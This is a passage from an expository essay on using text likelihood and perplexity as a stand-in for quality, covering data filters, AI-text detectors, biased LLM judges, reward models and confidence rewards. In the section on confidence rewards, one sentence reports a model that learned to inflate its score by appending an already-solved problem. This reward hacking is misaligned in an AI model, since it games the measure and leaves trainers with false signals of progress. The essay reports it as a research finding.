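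GPT-3's developers used a classifier of this kind. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored higher, but each difference was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject made a much larger difference. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Articles that used first- or second-person pronouns scored 5 points lower.

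The scores also matched several human standards poorly. For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, their correlation with examiners' grades was only 0.12. Answering a question about advertising raised an essay's predicted score by 67 points, while a high grade raised it by 3. The classifier scored reliable and unreliable news sources alike, and it gave fan fiction higher scores than Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays. A perplexity filter with the same reference texts would probably show some of these patterns, but Gururangan and colleagues tested only the classifier.

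Developers mainly want a filter to produce better models, and it could do that even if its results don't match examiners' judgments. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes perplexity as the best-performing criterion known at the time, but warns that it can let noisy text through. The paper's own filter uses only token frequency. It led to better benchmark results and needed 0.25 hours for a collection of six billion tokens, compared with 216 GPU-hours for perplexity. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) reports that, in an earlier comparison, a simple classifier beat all the heavier methods, including those that score text with a language model.

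Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether large models need filters at all. They trained models of different sizes for many passes over a 670-million-token sample of raw web text and five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped small models and short training runs. For models with at least 330 million parameters, raw text gave better results than any filtered version after enough training. The larger models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order.

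None of the five filters used perplexity, so the experiment tests filtering in general more than filtering by likelihood. Mohri and colleagues also measured success mainly by how well the models predicted other collections of text. A model could do well on that measure and still assign a higher probability to a calque than to the form in the handbooks, particularly if the raw web contains more calques than the filtered text.

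### Detectors and non-native writers

Some programs for detecting AI-written text treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote it. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but they rarely made this mistake with essays by American eighth-graders. The researchers thought this was because non-native writers use a narrower range of words, which makes their writing more predictable.

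This seems to conflict with the Swedish study of learners' essays, in which beginners' writing had the highest perplexity. Both results are possible because errors raise perplexity and plain vocabulary lowers it. A detector may therefore be more likely to flag a learner's writing if she has corrected her mistakes.

Not every detector shows this bias. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) built detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, using perplexity together with other linguistic features. They found near-perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. They trained the detectors on essays written for the same test, an advantage that a general-purpose detector lacks. Both studies also predate current models. A school that wants to use a detector would have to measure how often the detector wrongly flags its own students' work, for example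 by testing it on essays they wrote under supervision.

### Judges that overrate probable text

A model judge usually gives its rating in words or as a number, and nobody asks it for the text's likelihood. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether likelihood affects the rating anyway. For each text $t$, they calculated its log-likelihood given the task, $LS(t)$, and the difference between the judge's score and the human score after putting both on the same scale:

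$$US(t) = \text{Score}_{\text{model}}(t) - \text{Score}_{\text{human}}(t)$$

$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho(LS, US)$$

Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation. A positive result means that the judge tends to overrate probable texts and underrate improbable ones.

The study had GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 judge text from two tasks with human ratings: turning database entries into English sentences and correcting grammar. The necessary likelihoods were not available from GPT-3.5, so the study used Llama 2's for both judges.

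The remedy was to show the judge eight examples it had scored with especially strong bias, such as a probable text it had overrated, along with the correct human scores. The "before" columns show results for judges that saw eight random examples instead, so the improvement comes from the choice of examples.

| Task | Judge | Bias before | Bias after | Agreement with people before | Agreement with people after |
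|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data to text | Llama 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar correction | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction | Llama 2 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The remedy nearly eliminated Llama's bias on the first task but had little effect on GPT-3.5's. In grammar correction, none of the overall changes was statistically significant.

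Ohi and colleagues suggest that the bias is weaker for qualities of the text itself, such as fluency, than for qualities that depend on the source, such as relevance. That holds for the first task, where GPT-3.5's bias was 0.26 for fluency and 0.43 for relevance. But its highest bias, 0.46, was for grammar in the second task, and grammar is surely a quality of the text itself. A likelihood bias can therefore matter even when the model is judging only whether a sentence is correct.

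Part of the measured bias may come from random errors in the human ratings. If likelihood is a weak sign of quality and the judge rates quality perfectly, these errors will weaken likelihood's correlation with the human scores but not with the judge's scores. The BiasScore will then be above zero even though the judge is unbiased. Averaging scores from more raters per text would reduce this effect.

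### Self-preference and familiarity

Model judges often rate their own output too highly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measured this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The paper measures self-preference by this difference, and GPT-4's, at 52.0 percentage points, was the largest of the eight judges.

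The measure is sensitive to mistakes in the human votes. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs. If 5% of all votes went to the worse answer by accident, about 100 of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, and a judge that correctly preferred GPT-4's answer in those pairs would look biased.

To find the cause of this self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity for the judge and compared the judge's choices with people's. Most of the open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made no clear difference whether the judge or another model had written the answer. They concluded that a judge favours its own writing because that writing is familiar. However, they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference, so the explanation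 is an extrapolation for that model.

Several papers from 2026 test parts of this account. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judge models decide whether an output met specific requirements, many of which a program could check. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing outputs by the same rate for unrelated models' failing outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among outputs with similarly low perplexity. The table shows averages for nine open-weight judges.

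| Test | Quarter of outputs with lowest perplexity | Own outputs the judge recognised | Own outputs it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

The results for code are the best evidence that familiarity alone doesn't explain the bias. Judges still passed their own faulty programs too often relative to other low-perplexity programs, and only when they identified the program as their own. For medical advice, the excess is only 3%. The low-perplexity group is also a quarter of all outputs and covers a range of perplexities, so familiarity could still have some effect.

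Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked judges to choose between answers in different languages and found that most favoured English ones. Perplexity's correlation with a judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the language of the answers improved predictions of the preference, most of all for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

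Another possibility is that judges are bad at evaluating answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge still voted for the substitute, self-preference could not be the reason. On a set of mathematics problems, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54.1%, only 20.0 points more than it gave the substitutes. Across all their tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the apparent self-preference to the judge's uncertainty about hard questions. Because models tend to write alike, the substitutes could also have been familiar to the judge, so the result does not show how much of the remaining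 error comes from low perplexity.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences, then rate the selections without knowing who had made them. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that mostly used two neighbouring scores, self-preference on the average score was practically zero. The familiarity account predicts this result, because no model had written any of the sentences.

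But in the second half of the experiment, telling a judge that a selection was "your own" rather than another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. The selections were the same under either label, so their perplexity cannot explain the increase. Low perplexity is therefore one likely cause of overrating among several, and correcting for it would not make a judge impartial.

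### Whether training changes a judge's taste

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more uniform. If it also taught the model to reward uniform writing, models used as judges would penalise any writer that tried to be original. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through successive stages of training. At each stage, the model wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

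The writing did become more predictable. A base model from the other family found the trained OLMo-2 models' stories 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than their base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories 24% to 25% less surprising. For the judging, the researchers estimated how the probability $p_x$ of choosing story $x$ over story $y$ depended on each story's surprisal per token, $s$, and its length, $\ell$:

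$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y)$$

A negative $b$ means that the judge favours the more predictable story. When OLMo-2 judged which story was better, its $b$ went from −0.057 for the base model to −0.069 after all its training. The stories in a typical pair differed by 0.40 in surprisal, so training raised the predictable story's chance of being chosen by only half a percentage point. Zephyr's $b$ moved in the opposite direction, from +0.024 to +0.076. With only ten story prompts, the researchers could not rule out a larger change, and they put the upper limit at about five percentage points for the pairs that differed most.

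This result concerns how training changes a judge, so it is compatible with that of Wataoka and colleagues, since a judge may have favoured predictable text from the start. The main set of stories also had no human ratings. Every pair contained stories from different stages of training, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge prefers predictable text or the output of a particular stage.

When asked which story was more creative, all the trained judges failed a basic check that both base models had passed. One Zephyr model preferred a story's words in random order to the story itself 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it interpreted "creative" as "unusual". For anyone using a small model as a judge, the wording of the question may be a bigger risk than a hidden preference for probable text.

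Professional writers and model judges also disagree about creative writing. In 2024, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts assess 48 stories with 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity. Stories by professionals passed far more of the tests than stories by models. When language models applied the same tests, their verdicts did not correlate positively with the experts'. In 2025, Chakrabarty and others found that general-purpose models barely beat chance at predicting which of two passages was better written, while models trained on judgments of writing quality reached 74%. Training on labelled examples also helped with the Quebec sentences.

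### Human preferences for typical text

Developers tune chatbots with reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that these choices contain a typicality bias, in that people systematically favour familiar text. They verified the bias in existing preference data and explain it with well-known findings from cognitive psychology. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that annotators tended to choose the answer to which a base model assigned a higher likelihood, even when both answers were equally correct.

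More careful training of the reward model would not remove this bias. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that an annotator has an implicit preference $p^*(y)$ for each text and chooses $y_A$ over $y_B$ with probability

$$\frac{p^*(y_A)}{p^*(y_A) + p^*(y_B)}$$

They prove that a perfectly trained reward $r$ then satisfies $e^{r(y)} \propto p^*(y)$, so it reflects whatever influenced the annotator's choices, including familiarity.

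To see how much this can matter, suppose that the reward is the sum of a text's real quality $r_0(y)$ and a small bonus for its probability $p(y)$ under the base model, $r(y) = r_0(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$. In the usual idealised account of tuning, which multiplies the base model's probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the tuned model becomes

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_0(y)/\beta}$$

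If one of two equally good wordings is twice as common as the other, and $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ (figures chosen for illustration), annotators will choose the common wording 59% of the time, which is hard to notice in a small sample. But the exponent is 6, so the tuned model will use the common wording $2^6 = 64$ times as often as the other. If the common wording is a calque and the annotators don't know the rule against it, tuning will almost eliminate the form the handbooks prescribe.

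Real tuning is far from this ideal, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the text they should imitate. Annotators who know the norm could also counteract the effect, because their choices would lower $r_0$ for the calque. But Dumoulin and colleagues warn that these methods can have trouble learning from annotators who disagree, so a few trained editors in a large group might have little influence.

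*Verbalized Sampling* aims to recover some of the variety that tuning removed, without further training, by asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried a simpler request. They told a Zephyr model to write a story that it would give a probability below 10%, but the result was no less predictable than usual.

### Confidence as a reward

Some researchers have trained models without human preferences by rewarding them for being confident in their own answers. Without using an answer key, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for concentrating its probability on a few candidate tokens at each step. On mathematics problems, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and the improvement carried over better to writing code.

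The method also has clear failures. When Zhao and colleagues kept the scoring model fixed instead of updating it along with the model being trained, the trained model learned to raise its score by appending an already-solved problem to its answer. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested several rewards of this kind and found that reasoning improved at first but later fell below its starting level, and that instruction-tuned models hardly benefited.

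The early gains are plausible for mathematics, where a model's most confident answer is often right, but they give little reason to expect the method to teach a norm of usage. If a model writes a form the norm forbids two-thirds of the time, the easiest way for it to become more confident is to write that form every time. Wu and colleagues' translation experiment differs because its quality scores ultimately came from human ratings.

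### When only the top scorers remain

Filters, judges and rewards all select texts with high scores, so the quality of those texts matters more than the average relationship between score and quality. In the following invented example, an editor has rated 100 texts from 1 to 10. The texts are divided into groups, and for simplicity, all the texts in a group have the same score and rating.

| Group | Texts | Length-normalised score | Editor's rating |
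|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 20 | −6.0 | 1 |
| Clumsy | 30 | −4.5 | 4 |
| Well written | 45 | −3.5 | 8 |
| Repetitive boilerplate | 5 | −1.5 | 1 |

The correlation between score and rating is 0.60, which would look respectable in most of the translation and essay studies. But how useful the score is depends on how many texts the user keeps.

| Texts kept | Average rating |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 5.05 |
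| Top 50 | 7.3 |
| Top 20 | 6.25 |
| Top 10 | 4.5 |
| Top 5 | 1.0 |

Keeping the better-scoring half is a clear improvement. Keeping only the top ten is worse than choosing texts at random, because half of those ten are boilerplate. Training a model with the score as a reward would be worse still, because the model can produce more and more boilerplate, while a filter can only choose among existing texts.

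Discarding the top five texts would solve the problem here, since the next ten are all rated 8. SynthCoder similarly discards its lowest-perplexity examples. But the user knows where to cut only because an editor has rated the texts. Aiming for high surprisal would also be unsafe. In a small follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or less out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones.

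### Checks before relying on a score

Anyone who wants to use likelihood in place of an expert first needs some expert judgments to compare it with. At least two people who apply the standard professionally should rate the same sample of texts independently, without seeing the likelihood scores. Their agreement shows how well a perfect score could match expert ratings. The sample should resemble the texts the user will actually process, and the analysis should compare texts on the same subject and of similar length. The user should also test length alone as a predictor, since a likelihood score that does no better adds little. If the score will affect people, as with essays or job applications, the user should check how often it rejects good texts by non-native speakers and by writers of other dialects.

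An overall result can hide failures on the rules that matter most. Suppose a test has 95 pairs in which the correct form is also the usual one, and five in which most writers use the proscribed form. A score that follows usage will get the first 95 right and the other five wrong. The user should therefore list common proscribed forms from the relevant handbook, report the results for them separately, and use the list to check texts directly. The list should also include rare forms that the handbook accepts, to test whether the score rejects forms just because they are rare.

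The next step is to repeat the comparison with more than one model and several scoring functions, including total log-probability, the length-normalised score and SLOR. If the conclusion changes with the formula, length or word frequency is probably affecting the scores. The equivalent check for a model judge is to vary the wording of the question, reverse the order of the texts and hide who wrote them. Scrambled copies are also easy to add, and a judge that prefers them to the originals is useless for applying any standard.

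Finally, an expert should read a random sample of the texts that score above the user's planned cutoff. If she reads 50 and finds no bad ones, the true share of bad texts could still be about 6%, so a project that can tolerate few errors needs a larger sample. When the score serves as a reward, she has to repeat this check during training, because the model's output shifts toward whatever raises the score.
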